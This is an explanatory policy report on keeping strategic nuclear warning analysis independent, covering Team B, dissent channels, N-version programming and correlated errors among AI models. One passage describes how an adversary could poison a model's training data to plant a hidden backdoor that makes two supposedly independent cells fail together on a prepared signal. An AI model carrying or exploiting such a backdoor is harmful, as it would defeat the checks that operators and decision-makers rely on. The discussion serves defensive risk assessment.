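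In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested structured techniques on AI models rather than human analysts. They gave 15 models incomplete evidence from 988 cases, including accident investigations and computer failures, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. In one version, the models could also use 12 techniques adapted from an intelligence manual. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and its ranking of the models closely matched the ranking by human experts.

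The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by almost 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. Strong models did not benefit consistently more or less than weak ones. The techniques did harm partly by causing a model to discard hypotheses it might otherwise have kept. An agency would therefore have to test each new model with and without the techniques. A hypothesis can also get a high rating because it seems well grounded and useful, even if it is false.

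Cheaper analysis may also lead an organization to employ fewer analysts. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at a US Army college that compared a staff of 14 students with two students using specialized AI agents. Even if two people with AI can write an equally good report, there are 12 fewer people to examine the evidence and perhaps notice a mistake. AI agents could replace some of that checking, but the ones in this experiment all ran on one company's platform and might share its errors.

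### A team chosen for its views

The most famous parallel cell in American intelligence dealt with Soviet nuclear forces. Official forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had repeatedly been too low during the 1960s, and outside critics thought the CIA was still too optimistic. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let three teams of outsiders examine the same evidence as the government's analysts. Two teams covered technical subjects, air defense and missile accuracy. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet strategic objectives and became known as Team B.

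Team B's members could see classified evidence and were free to reach their own conclusions. But the organizers had deliberately chosen people with a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions than the official estimates, as the team acknowledged in its report. The team concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Some of the team's reasoning shows what can happen when everyone in a cell begins with the same suspicion. The team found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, yet it suggested that such a system might already be in service. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

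The Senate intelligence committee reviewed the Team B episode in 1978 and objected that the team represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. The choice of members had largely determined the conclusion, so leaders learned from the team's dissent only that its members were hawkish, which they already knew. The same conclusion from a team chosen without regard to its members' views would have been much stronger evidence.

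A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates since the mid-1970s had also exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernize. A second team with a different bias might have caught this error, but Team B pushed in the same direction.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocates

In 1973, Israeli military intelligence wrongly believed that Egypt would not attack until it had certain weapons. After the surprise attack that October, the service created a small department to challenge its own assessments. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary". Its officers write papers opposing the main research division's conclusions and can send them directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior leaders.

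This arrangement solved several problems, because the department was permanent, had access to secret intelligence and did not need permission from the analysts it criticized. Yet according to Israeli press reports, its warnings in the weeks before Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, did not change the prevailing view. The military's inquiries, published in 2025, found that intelligence officers had long believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

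One possible explanation is that leaders learn to discount people whose job is to disagree. If an advocate warns of an attack every time, the warning alone doesn't change the odds of an attack, although any new facts or arguments in it might. Suppose instead that a parallel cell is free to agree, and that it warns before 60 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of other cases. Its warning is six times as likely when an attack is coming, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by six.

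The Israeli department was probably between these extremes, since its officers could choose which assessments to attack and how strongly. We also can't tell from a single failure how often its papers improved other decisions that attracted no attention. But while the department had the right to send a paper to a general, the general did not have to answer it.

### Red teams for nuclear warheads

Congress has written into law a more detailed requirement to challenge assessments of American nuclear weapons. Every year, the heads of the three nuclear weapons laboratories assess whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2003 requires each head to use one or more red teams, which review and challenge the laboratory's assessment and give the head their findings and recommendations.

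By law, the laboratory head must then summarize and discuss the red team's relevant findings in the annual report, even if the head rejects them. The secretaries of energy and defense may add comments but must pass the report to the president unchanged, and the president sends it to Congress.

The arrangement is not fully independent, because each head sets up the team that reviews their own assessment. It also benefits from a yearly schedule and physical evidence that experts can re-examine. Analysts who must judge an adversary's intentions in two days have neither. But the same requirement for a summary and a reply could apply to strategic-warning reports, and meeting it might take only a paragraph.

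### The intelligence cuts of 2025

Legal duties to check analysis have outlasted some offices that did similar work. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. The plan closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range report on possible global developments. Gabbard's office said a draft of the next report had violated analytic standards to promote a political agenda.

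Three months earlier, Gabbard had dismissed the acting head and the deputy head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. The council had recently contradicted the administration's claims that the Venezuelan government controlled a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she dismissed them to end the politicization of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome conclusion. Either way, analysts could see that senior people had lost their jobs soon after a disputed assessment.

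Congress amended the act in December 2025 but kept sections 1017, 1019 and 1020. They require the director to assign responsibility for alternative analysis and analytic integrity, but do not set a minimum staff, budget or number of reviews. A director can therefore comply by giving the work to one person who already has other duties. The size of the staff now doing this work is not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the requirement is still carried out.

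### How to design a parallel cell

For strategic nuclear warning, a cell of three or four experienced analysts would be a reasonable start, because the benefit of averaging more judgments levels off quickly. Neither the chief of the main team nor an outside critic should choose them for their opinions. An agency could draw them at random from a list of qualified people, although this may sometimes produce three people who agree. It could also replace one analyst every few months so that the group does not settle into a fixed view.

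The cell needs its own access to the original reports and sensor data. Team B used the same evidence as the analysts it was checking, which was acceptable for a dispute about interpretation, but sharing evidence would be a poor way to catch a forged document or a faulty data feed. Completely separate data is often impossible because there may be only one agent or satellite in the right place. In that case, the cell should at least examine the raw report instead of the main team's summary.

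Members of a parallel cell should record their estimates and main reasons before they see the main team's conclusion or talk to one another. Otherwise, if a senior analyst speaks first, the other two may adopt that view. Members can then compare notes and revise, but their first answers should stay on file so that the agency can later check whether discussion made the estimates better or worse. Recording the first answers takes little time.

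Finally, the official who receives the cell's report should have to state in writing what they accept, what they reject and why. This could be a page if there are days available, or two sentences attached to the assessment that goes to the president if there are only hours. The requirement would ensure that the president learns of the disagreement, which neither the law on alternative analysis nor a devil's advocate's right to circulate papers guarantees. It cannot make anyone change their mind, and a hurried official may write something perfunctory.

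An agency would still need to check whether its cell's judgments were accurate. According to Artner and colleagues, the regular reviews of American intelligence reports did not assess accuracy. If the cell gives numerical estimates, the agency can score them against smaller, more frequent events, such as missile tests, troop movements and exercises. Within a year or two, the scores would show whether the cell's disagreements with the main team were usually worth hearing, though they would not prove that the cell could recognize preparations for a nuclear attack.

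## What happens when separate analysts rely on the same automated tool?

A parallel cell of analysts can work in its own room, record its estimate before talking to anyone, and still repeat the main team's mistake because both used the same program. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Ariane 5's two guidance computers failed this way. Giving each team its own program helps, but programs written by different people, and AI models trained by different companies, still make many of the same mistakes.

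### How one fault reaches two cells

Two cells with no staff in common may still share most of their equipment and information.

| What the cells share | How it could mislead both | What might reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor feed | Sunlight or a failed detector looks like a launch | A sensor of another type |
| A data-fusion program | The program joins unrelated tracks into one missile, or discards a real one | Separate displays for each sensor |
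| Training data | Two models both misjudge a missile that was missing from the data | A person or program that does not depend on that data |
| An interface | Both screens hide doubtful tracks | The unfiltered list of tracks |
| A vendor update | A new version brings the same fault to both cells overnight | A cell still running the old version |
| An adversary's deception | An enemy imitates signals that the software treats as harmless | Intelligence from outside the sensor network |

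Deception differs from the other causes because an enemy can look for a weakness that both cells share. An attacker could poison an AI model's training data or tamper with its code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo on AI in nuclear command systems. This would create a backdoor that might stay hidden because large models are hard to inspect. The two cells could then show healthy disagreement on every routine test and still fail together on the signal the attacker had prepared.

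A shared tool can also link errors in strategic warning to errors in attack assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) notes that AI is entering intelligence analysis and decision support as well as systems closer to the weapons. If intelligence analysts and warning crews relied on the same model, one error could raise the expected chance of an attack and then make a false alarm seem to confirm it. The group wants every nuclear state to hold regular independent reviews of such risks. A review could begin by listing everything that two supposedly separate teams share.

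### Separately written programs failed together

Copying a program does not protect against its design faults, because every copy has them. In the late 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is used. They hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a problem close to missile warning. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threatening object, and if so signal the launch of an interceptor. After each program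 had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

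In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. If three programs picked at random had voted, two or more would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, a 19-fold improvement. With three independent programs, the figure would have been about one. By the correlation formula given earlier, the errors of two average programs had a ρ of only about 0.02. When each judge is already very reliable, even a slight correlation can account for most of the errors that remain after voting.

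Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. Others considered only one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification, and students at both universities made the same ones. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them too. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Analysts looking at an ambiguous track may well make the same mistakes as each other for that reason.

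The experiment used students, one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines or less. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that calculations assuming independence overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions were useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how programmers worked would do little to reduce the shared faults.

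Cost also held the method back, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post, reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that AI has made programs much cheaper to write. But the versions may be less diverse if the same AI model writes them all.

Some early users of paired programs had a safe default when the programs disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control train signals and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the automatic control of the flaps and slats, and the crew could still land safely. A warning center has no such default. Treating a disagreement as an attack risks a false alarm, and treating it as harmless risks missing a real one, so a person has to resolve it.

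### How nuclear plant regulators handle shared faults

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required reactor designers to consider common-mode failures, which it calls common-cause failures. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for its reviewers, acknowledges that nobody can fully test most digital control systems or predict how often such failures will happen. Redundant channels are vulnerable if they have the same design, run copies of the same software, or interact in unnoticed ways. A shared fault can stop a safety system from working when the plant needs it, which corresponds to a miss, or start the system when nothing is wrong, which corresponds to a false alarm.

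A binding regulation requires designers to use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical" to keep a reactor's protection system working. In 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* added detail. An applicant must analyze each plausible shared failure and show that the plant can prevent it or limit the harm, or that the risk can safely be treated as insignificant. Otherwise, the plant needs a backup that the same fault is unlikely to disable. The backup can do the same job or a different one that deals with the problem. Operators acting by hand can serve as the backup if they have enough time.

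The policy also requires main control room displays and controls that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail when it does, unless the applicant proposes something comparably safe. Strategic Air Command's direct sensor feeds served roughly this purpose in 1980. A warning center could adopt the requirement almost word for word.

The American rules are becoming both more explicit and more flexible. The engineering standard that NRC regulations incorporate dates from 1991 and has no clause on common-cause failure. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition, which would require designers to address such failures. But the 2023 policy grew out of *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), in which the NRC's top staff official asked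 to let some plants do without a diverse automatic backup if the risk was low enough.

A broader rewrite of the regulations would let applicants depart from the general design criteria, including the diversity requirement, if they justified it in their application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside experts, supported the rewrite in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warned that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new vulnerabilities.

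The operating record gives some support to strict separation. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) summarizes an industry study of digital failures at US plants from 1987 to 2006. In 27 of 49 events involving safety systems, redundant channels shared a defect, but none of these defects disabled a whole system. The industry study attributed this to simple designs as well as the rules on redundancy and independence, so separation may explain only part of the result. Non-safety control systems often shared power supplies and communication links, and some of their failures caused unplanned changes in reactor power.

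A testing feature that reaches every channel can also spread a fault to all of them. Only one software defect could have disabled an entire safety system, and it was in a self-testing feature. It might have blocked the signal to inject emergency cooling water, though operators could have intervened manually. The line-check messages involved in NORAD's June 1980 false alarm were also a testing feature.

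### Do two people catch more of a machine's errors than one?

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in more detail. Students flew simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

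Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. If two people had each missed events independently at the average rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

Instructing students to verify everything the aid told them also had no significant effect, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each of its messages. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. This suggests that training may help warning-center officers reject a program's false alarm but do less to help them notice an attack the program failed to detect.

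The pairs in this experiment shared a display instead of working as parallel cells. One student pressed all the buttons, and the other also had multiplication problems to do. The students had much less at stake than warning officers do. A companion study found the same kinds of error in crews of professional pilots, but it did not compare them with pilots working alone. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that a second officer at the same console will catch the software's mistakes, but they do not show how two people would do if they worked apart and recorded separate answers.

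### Different AI models share many mistakes

An agency might try to prevent shared errors by giving each cell a different AI model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In one data set, 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

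The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch the ones that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows how shared errors can limit the value of voting. In this 2026 test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Weak models outvoting strong ones could explain part of the gap, and an agency would not know in advance which model was best. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote often overrode a correct minority answer. Passing every dissent to an analyst would preserve those answers,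 but the analyst would still have to work out which model was right.

Models that agree on a "wrong" answer are not always mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in a test had apparently failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and in some cases the test was at fault. A warning center that measures shared errors will need to check its answer key, particularly for old events whose cause nobody established.

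Models can also exclude the same cases. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each chose a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of this agreement was probably justified, since some applicants were a poor match. But if every filter likewise ranked a missile as harmless, nobody would consider it.

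People who use different assistants may still get similar ideas. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Two analysts who ask different assistants for other explanations of a troop movement may therefore start with nearly the same list. They would do better to write their own lists before asking.

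None of these models judged missile tracks, and a program that classifies infrared signals may behave differently from one that answers exam questions. But real attacks are so rare that developers of warning software all have to train it on the same few kinds of launches, tests and simulations.

A center short of staff could use AI agents as its second cell. They could help by listing rival explanations or looking for missing data, but they would judge another model's work poorly if they shared its mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same error. An AI cell should not count as a second judgment until tests show how often it and the main cell's software fail on the same cases.

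### Making the second cell more independent

Buying a second tool from another company may do little by itself to reduce shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other differences, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly described any connection. A buyer should therefore ask what base model and training data each product uses. A program that calculates a missile's path from the laws of motion would probably differ more from a trained model than a second trained model would. No dependable score exists for such differences, and the NRC warns its reviewers not to rely solely on the one available score, which nobody has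 benchmarked.

A cell of analysts who work only from raw data avoids the shared program. In another of Skitka's experiments, the automated aid failed to announce six events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of them, while students who had it missed 2.44. The unaided students did worse on the other 88 events, responding correctly to 72 compared with 83. A raw-data cell would therefore be less accurate than aided analysts on most days, but more accurate when the software failed. It would still rely on the same sensors as the other analysts, so it could not detect a fault or deception that had already corrupted the sensor data.

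A cheaper option is to stagger updates. One cell could keep the old version of a program for several weeks after the other installed the new one, and officers could investigate any case where the two versions gave different results. This would expose a fault introduced by the update, but not one that both versions shared. The delay could also leave a known security hole open or keep one cell from recognizing a new type of missile, so urgent fixes would need an exception.

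A serious objection to deliberately making the second tool different is that it may well be worse, since the best tool is already in use. Suppose the main program gives a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless events and misses 5 percent of attacks. The center can add a similar program with the same error rates, or a very different one that errs twice as often. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

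| Added program | Its error rate | Correlation with the main program | Both wrong | Programs disagree | Attacks missed if both must report one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 5% | 0.7 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Different but worse | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 13.2% |

If the center requires both programs to report an attack, the different program is a bad choice because it doubles the number of missed attacks. If an officer instead checks the raw data whenever the programs disagree, the different program is more useful because it halves the errors that neither program reveals. But it also produces four times as many disagreements, which for 200 ambiguous events a month would mean about 23 checks instead of six. Analysts with hours or days could manage this easily, while a crew with minutes might have time for only one or two checks.

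The second program also needs its own maintenance, security testing and operator training, even when AI makes the code cheap to write. A separate display of the raw sensor data may be a better first purchase.

A center can measure how independent its cells are by injecting faults, such as false tracks, missing data or a deliberately corrupted update, and recording which cells notice each one. Suppose it injects 200 faults and each of two cells misses 20. If the cells err independently, they should both miss the same fault about twice. If they both miss the same 11 faults, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The center must run these tests on equipment with no connection to the live system, since simulated attack data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

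Such tests can expose a strong correlation but cannot prove that none exists. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require. Knight and Leveson's programs had each passed 200 acceptance tests, but a random set of that size had only about a one-in-five chance of including any case on which two or more programs failed together.

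## Do formal dissent channels change decisions?

A second team of analysts, or one officer who distrusts the software, can prevent a mistake only if the decision-maker hears about the disagreement. Several American agencies have formal procedures for reporting dissent to leaders, who may change the policy, answer the dissenter but keep the policy, or file the objection without answering it. In publicly known cases, they have seldom changed the policy.

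### Who may dissent, and who must answer

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In November 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Richard Nixon called a senior official to demand that the department fire the signers, but it did not. In February 1971 the department gave its staff a right to dissent. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the chair of a forum for younger officers objected that nobody had to act on the dissents. In April 1972 the department formally created the channel and made its policy planning staff responsible for answering dissents.

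The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its internal manual, sets out the channel's rules. Any American employee of the department or of the aid agency USAID could file a dissent message, but contractors and foreign staff could not. The message had to concern foreign policy, and the author had to lack another adequate way to raise the issue. The author did not need a supervisor's approval, and an ambassador who received a message had to transmit it promptly. The policy planning staff then sent copies to the secretary of state and other senior officials.

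A National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a major question, must by law include alternative views held by the agencies. An agency dissents as an institution, so an analyst who disagrees must first persuade the agency's leaders. The dissent appears in the same document as the majority's judgment, but nobody has to reply to it.

Employees of the NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, can formally dissent in two ways. They can refuse to concur with a document still under review and explain why, or they can object to an established agency position by filing a differing professional opinion. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes new, much shorter deadlines for both.

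NASA adopted its dissent procedure after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which killed seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of possible damage to the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority (NASA, *Technical Authority FAQs*). NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which guide a dissent up the management chain, if necessary to the head of the agency (NASA, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, 2023).

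NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* sets three conditions for a formal dissent. The objection must have a sound rationale, and the dissenter must think it important enough for higher managers to decide and must ask for a formal resolution. Preferring another option is not enough. In urgent cases, NASA's project rules let the two sides present their disagreement orally and write it up afterward.

| Procedure | Who may dissent | Who receives it | Time for a reply | Protection |
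|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department channel (1998 rules) | American employees | The secretary and other senior officials | Acknowledgment in 2 working days, reply normally in 30 to 60 | No penalty in performance reviews; the inspector general investigates reprisals |
| Intelligence estimate | An agency | Every reader of the full estimate | No reply required | The agency's name replaces the analyst's |
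| NRC non-concurrence | Eligible employees | Managers handling the document | Target of 11 to 15 business days | NRC policy forbids retaliation |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Eligible employees | Senior managers | Target of 11 to 21 business days | NRC policy forbids retaliation |
| NASA Formal Dissent | Individual team members | Successively higher managers | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | NASA policy forbids retribution and suppression |

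The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reviewed dissent channels at six agencies. Its *Stifling Dissent* distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement from those that also try to resolve it. NASA's clearly does both, because a higher manager has to decide. A State Department dissenter is entitled to a reply, but the policy can go ahead before the reply arrives.

### What became of the dissents

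Staff rarely use these procedures. The State Department received an average of almost nine dissent messages a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. It had about 25,000 American employees in 2017, so nine messages would be one for every 2,800 employees. NRC staff use their two procedures at most about ten times a year, while the agency makes thousands of decisions.

Low use of a dissent channel could mean that people settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to use it. *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, reports that in the 1980s many diplomats said they feared using the State Department's channel, and that they filed only five cables in one year. The department's director general suggested that the decline might instead be a sign of success. The number of cables can't show which explanation is right, but an anonymous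 staff survey could help.

The clearest claim that a State Department dissent message changed policy concerns Bosnia. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's “Dissent Channel”* (2017) reports that some people credit a leaked 1992 message with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords, but the accords came three years later, after many other events had pushed American policy the same way. NASA says dissents have led to numerous safety improvements but gives no count.

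Berndt and Holzer think the State Department channel has more influence than its critics think. They report that dissent messages have led officials to adjust policies and timetables or begin reviews. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel, so they had unusual access but also a reason to defend it. The recent messages they describe remain secret. The public record may understate the channel's influence, because a diplomat has more reason to leak a dissent that failed than one that succeeded.

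The most famous dissent came a year before the formal channel. In April 1971, staff at the American consulate in Dhaka protested that their government was doing nothing about mass killings by the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh. Berndt and Holzer mention seven staff members taking part, while the Congressional Research Service counts Consul General Archer Blood and 20 of his staff. Nixon valued his friendship with Pakistan's president and kept his policy. His administration pressed the State Department to move Blood back to Washington.

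The 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how a correct dissent can enter the record without affecting the decision. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" and doubted that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. After the invasion, inspectors found no restarted program. The bureau did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

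The dissent was in the classified estimate, but readers of the public version learned only that "most analysts" thought the program had restarted, not which agency disagreed or why. In July 2003 a senior official told reporters that President George W. Bush and his national security adviser had not read the whole estimate. A dissent can therefore reach the right office and still have little chance of influencing the decision.

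In January 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees reportedly signed a dissent message opposing President Donald Trump's order barring travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries. No official count is public, and the Congressional Research Service takes its figure of "nearly 1,000" from news reports. The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* gives a similar number. The next-largest message at that time, about Syria, had 51 signers. Trump revised the order after courts blocked it, so the revision is not evidence that the dissent persuaded him.

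On July 13, 2021, about two dozen American officials at the embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable warning that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after US troops left, and urging a faster evacuation. They received an answer. The next day, the administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but it had already been planning them. Secretary of State Antony Blinken testified that he had taken the cable into account. He added that the officials who sent it had not predicted a collapse before the withdrawal was complete.

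Kabul fell 23 working days after the officials sent the cable. The channel's usual time limit would have allowed at least another week for a reply. Blinken answered sooner, but staff facing a fast-moving crisis cannot rely on a secretary to do so.

A 2006 shuttle flight is a better example of a leader answering dissent in time. NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both formally opposed launching Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their reasons before overruling them. The dissenters did not try to stop the flight, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight succeeded, but that does not prove Griffin was right about the risk.

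### Fear, leaks and ritual

Written protections against reprisal may bar a supervisor from mentioning a dissent in a performance review, but the supervisor can still give the dissenter a worse assignment, and the link may be hard to prove. Many employees told POGO that dissent channels were a waste of time and that they feared retaliation, although some who had used the channels said they had faced no retaliation.

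Leaks make the problem harder. The State Department promises confidentiality partly so that staff can be frank and leaders can listen without appearing to give in. A message passed among 1,000 people is unlikely to stay confidential. If it leaks, it may become a public protest, which can draw attention to a failing policy but gives leaders a reason to treat later dissents as political attacks. Congress can also weaken confidentiality. In 2023, a House committee used a subpoena to get access to the Kabul cable, which helped lawmakers examine the withdrawal but may have made future authors more cautious.

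Leaders can also value a channel mainly for how it makes them look. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) describes how the Nixon administration, which wanted to improve its reputation, presented the new channel to the public as giving ordinary diplomats more influence. An agency could acknowledge every dissent on time without seriously reconsidering any decision. To detect this, it could publish how many dissents led to a change, how many were refused with reasons, and how many are still waiting for an answer.

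### The channels in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, more than 700 American officials signed a cable urging Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. Some signed anonymously, and the cable quickly reached the press. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that it prompted inquiries from Congress but did not save the agency. One of the cable's writers said that the secretary had publicly denied that it existed, and another called the effort apparently fruitless.

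The formal channel survived, and State Department rules from January 2026 still mention it, but it is less clear whether diplomats feel safe using it. *Trust is Gone* (2026), a report by the diplomats' union AFSA, draws on 1,061 survey responses from active members. Some respondents described pressure to make their reports fit political views in Washington, and said unwelcome news went unreported. The survey does not show how common this was, because discontented members may have been more likely to respond. But such pressure would do more harm than a weak dissent channel, because it would keep some facts from reaching leaders at all.

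The NRC changed its dissent procedures in March 2026. Non-concurrences historically took 59 business days, and the NRC now aims to finish them in 11 to 15 days. It had aimed to finish differing professional opinions in 135 business days, a goal it sometimes missed, and now aims for 11 to 21 days. Staff who review a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish. The NRC will also rank each dissent by its importance to safety and will not spend new resources on an issue it has already addressed.

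Congress told the NRC that dissents should affect its schedules only in proportion to their importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also recommended faster reviews scaled to safety importance. A fast answer can help dissenters, since it may arrive before the decision is final. Ranking dissents by safety importance is riskier, because dissenters often object that their managers have underestimated a danger. The NRC's top staff official expects the faster reviews to be just as thorough. Two trials averaged 7.5 days, but that is too few to show whether reviewers will miss more problems.

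A dissent can reach decision-makers along with the proposal it criticizes, as a recent NRC case shows. In a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that a colleague had refused to concur on how inspectors should screen out minor problems. Whatever they thought of the objection, the commissioners knew about it when they approved what appears to be the same proposal on March 25, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that they also told staff to make the screening more efficient.

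More than 280 current and former NASA employees published a letter of "formal dissent" in July 2025 against what they called rapid and wasteful changes, Flying reported. They complained of a culture of fear and objected to weakening the technical authorities. NASA's dissent procedure covers engineering and project decisions, so it offered little help against budget and staffing policies set by the White House.

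### A dissent inside the warning report

None of these channels would work during a missile alert if the dissenter had to file separately. A State Department rule offers a better model. When two offices cannot agree on a proposed action, the office proposing it must send the other's dissent up with the proposal, so the senior official sees both positions before deciding.

A warning report could do the same by giving each center its own line. Each would state its confidence that an attack was under way, whether its crew had checked the raw sensor data, and its main reason. An invented report might read:

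| Center | Confidence in an attack | Raw data checked? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite crew | High | Yes, satellite only | Heat from several apparent launches |
| Main warning center | High | No, fused display only | Software matches the tracks to known missiles |
| Second center, with separate software | Low | Yes, satellite and radar | Radars should have detected missiles by now and have not |

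A leader who saw only "high confidence" would miss the most important fact in the table. The raw-data column is useful because the second "high" may only repeat the software's conclusion from the satellite's heat data.

Each crew should enter its line before seeing the others, then be free to revise it with a new time stamp. The centers should send their lines directly to every command post that receives the assessment, because if all the lines went through one center, its supervisor or software could remove a dissent. Supervisors could add comments but not alter or delete an entry. If a center had not reported, the assessment would go out without waiting for it and mark it "no report" so that nobody mistook its silence for agreement.

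Inside each center, an officer who disagreed with the shift commander could add a short objection to that center's line. Confidentiality like the State Department's would offer little protection, because everyone in a crew of five would know who had objected. The officer would depend on a rule against reprisals, enforced by an outside inspector. Reviewers should give the officer a written reply within a few weeks of the event, even if the alarm was plainly false.

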